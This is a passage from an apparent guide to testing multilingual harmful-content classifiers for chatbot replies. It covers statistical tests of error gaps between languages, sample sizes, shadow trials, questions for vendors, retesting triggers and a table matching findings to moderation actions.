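| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A permutation test shows whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce:

1. Record whether the scorer was right or wrong on each case, and calculate the gap between the best and worst languages.
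2. Put all these results together, shuffle them, and deal them back out so that each language has as many cases as before.
3. Calculate the gap again. Any gap that remains is due to chance, because the shuffling has broken the link between results and languages.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

Cases that come from the same template have to move as a group in the shuffle. Otherwise the test will underestimate how large a gap can arise by chance.

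Checking gaps against chance can change how a deployer reads a comparison. For the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, the gap in false alarms was no larger than chance would produce, but the gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected from chance. A deployer with these results should ignore the ranking for false alarms and act on the one for misses.

An ordinary bootstrap interval for the gap between the highest and lowest error rates, made by resampling the cases, can suggest a difference between languages when there is none. In simulations where the true gap was zero, the 95% interval never included zero, because the gap can't be negative. It is better to report each language's error rate with its Wilson interval, along with the observed gap and the gap expected by chance.

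If a classifier's error rate is 10% in most languages but 20% in one, a deployer needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. The deployer needs this many harmful cases and this many harmless ones, so checking hate detection in six languages for a 10-point difference takes about 2,400 cases in total.

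The harmful half is hard to find in a log. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a deployer would need about 200,000 replies in each language to find 200. Most deployers will need native speakers to write the harmful cases instead, and the resulting miss rate may not hold for real traffic. Translating English cases is cheaper, but it tests how well the scorer handles translations rather than text written by native speakers.

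### Running the scorer without acting on it

The deployer next runs the scorer on live replies for a few weeks without acting on its flags. This is easy with Salesforce's Trust Layer because the application can ignore the flag. Harmful replies will reach users during the trial as they would without a scorer, so a product for children or patients should keep its existing human checks.

A trial shows how much work reviewers will have, which a labelled sample can't. If the scorer flags 1,000 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checks will take about 33 hours of staff time a day. The trial also shows how often scoring fails, how much delay it adds, and whether flags cluster in one language or feature. Reviewers should keep labelling some unflagged replies too.

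When reviewers confirm an error, Microsoft tells customers to check the text against the category definitions, then try a different severity threshold, a blocklist for missed content, or a custom category. If those don't work, the customer should send Microsoft the text, its context, the reason given for the flag, and the changes already tried. Each change also affects how other texts are classified, so a deployer that lowers a threshold because of one missed threat should rerun its whole test set before keeping the change.

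### Questions for the vendor

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on setting thresholds and disclose more about their services' limitations. Until they do, a deployer has to ask:

- What are the false-positive rate and miss rate for each category in each language, and how many texts is each rate based on?
- Were the test texts prompts, social media posts or chatbot replies, and how long were they?
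- Who labelled them, and did native speakers write them or a machine translate them?
- Do errors fall more heavily on particular groups or dialects? Microsoft tells its customers to check this, so it is fair to ask whether the vendor has.
- What does a score of 0.8 mean, and on what kind of text did the vendor check that?
- Which threshold sets the flag, and can customers change it?
- How do the rules and the model combine, and can customers see which one caused a flag?
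- Which model and word-list versions are running, how much notice do customers get of a change, and how long will the old version stay available?
- What does the service return when it fails or receives an unsupported language?
- What does the locale setting change? Salesforce doesn't say.

A vendor may have good reasons for not publishing its word list, but it should be able to give error rates. If it gives only an average over all languages, the deployer should treat each language as untested.

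### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the scorer, used on one kind of text. These changes call for new tests:

- After a new scoring model, run all the labelled texts and functional tests through it and choose the thresholds again. For a short time, score live replies with both versions and have people label those on which the flags differ.
- After a word-list change, run the old and new lists on stored replies and check every reply whose result changes. The model's own results are unaffected.
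- After adding a language, repeat the whole procedure with speakers of that language. Results from a related language aren't enough.
- After a new use, such as moving from internal drafts to messages that go straight to customers, reconsider the definitions and the costs of errors, then sample the new texts.
- After changing the chatbot's language model, label a new sample of replies, because a scorer's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text.

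A deployer should also validate the scores again when the labelling model changes. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by at least ten points between language models labelling the same content. Pinterest therefore checks each new version against a set labelled by its policy specialists.

A deployer should also repeat the tests on a schedule, perhaps every six months, because hosted scorers can change without notice and people invent new insults.

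### Deciding what the scores are good for

The scorer with 40% precision and a recall between 36% and 88% isn't good enough to block replies on its own, since it would stop 600 harmless replies for every 400 harmful ones. It could still be useful for choosing which replies people check. Its owner shouldn't tell anyone that unflagged replies are safe. The same scorer can be fit for different uses in different categories and languages:

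| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Precision on unused test data is above the pass mark, and contrast cases pass | Block automatically, and give users a way to object |
| Recall is acceptable, but many flags are wrong | Have people review flagged replies |
| The range for recall includes values the deployer can't accept | Don't treat unflagged replies as safe; label more of them, and have people check high-risk replies |
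| Flags are too unreliable for single replies, but results on a fixed control set are stable | Report trends only |
| False alarms cluster on one group, or on quotations and refusals | Stop automatic blocking in that category until a retest passes |
| The rules add many false alarms and few catches | Remove the entries responsible and test again |
| A language has unusual error rates, but the scorer ranks its texts well | Set a separate threshold for that language and test it on new texts |
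| The scorer ranks texts in a language little better than chance | Don't use it in that language; have fluent speakers review replies |
| A language has too few labelled cases to judge | Treat it as untested and rely on human review |
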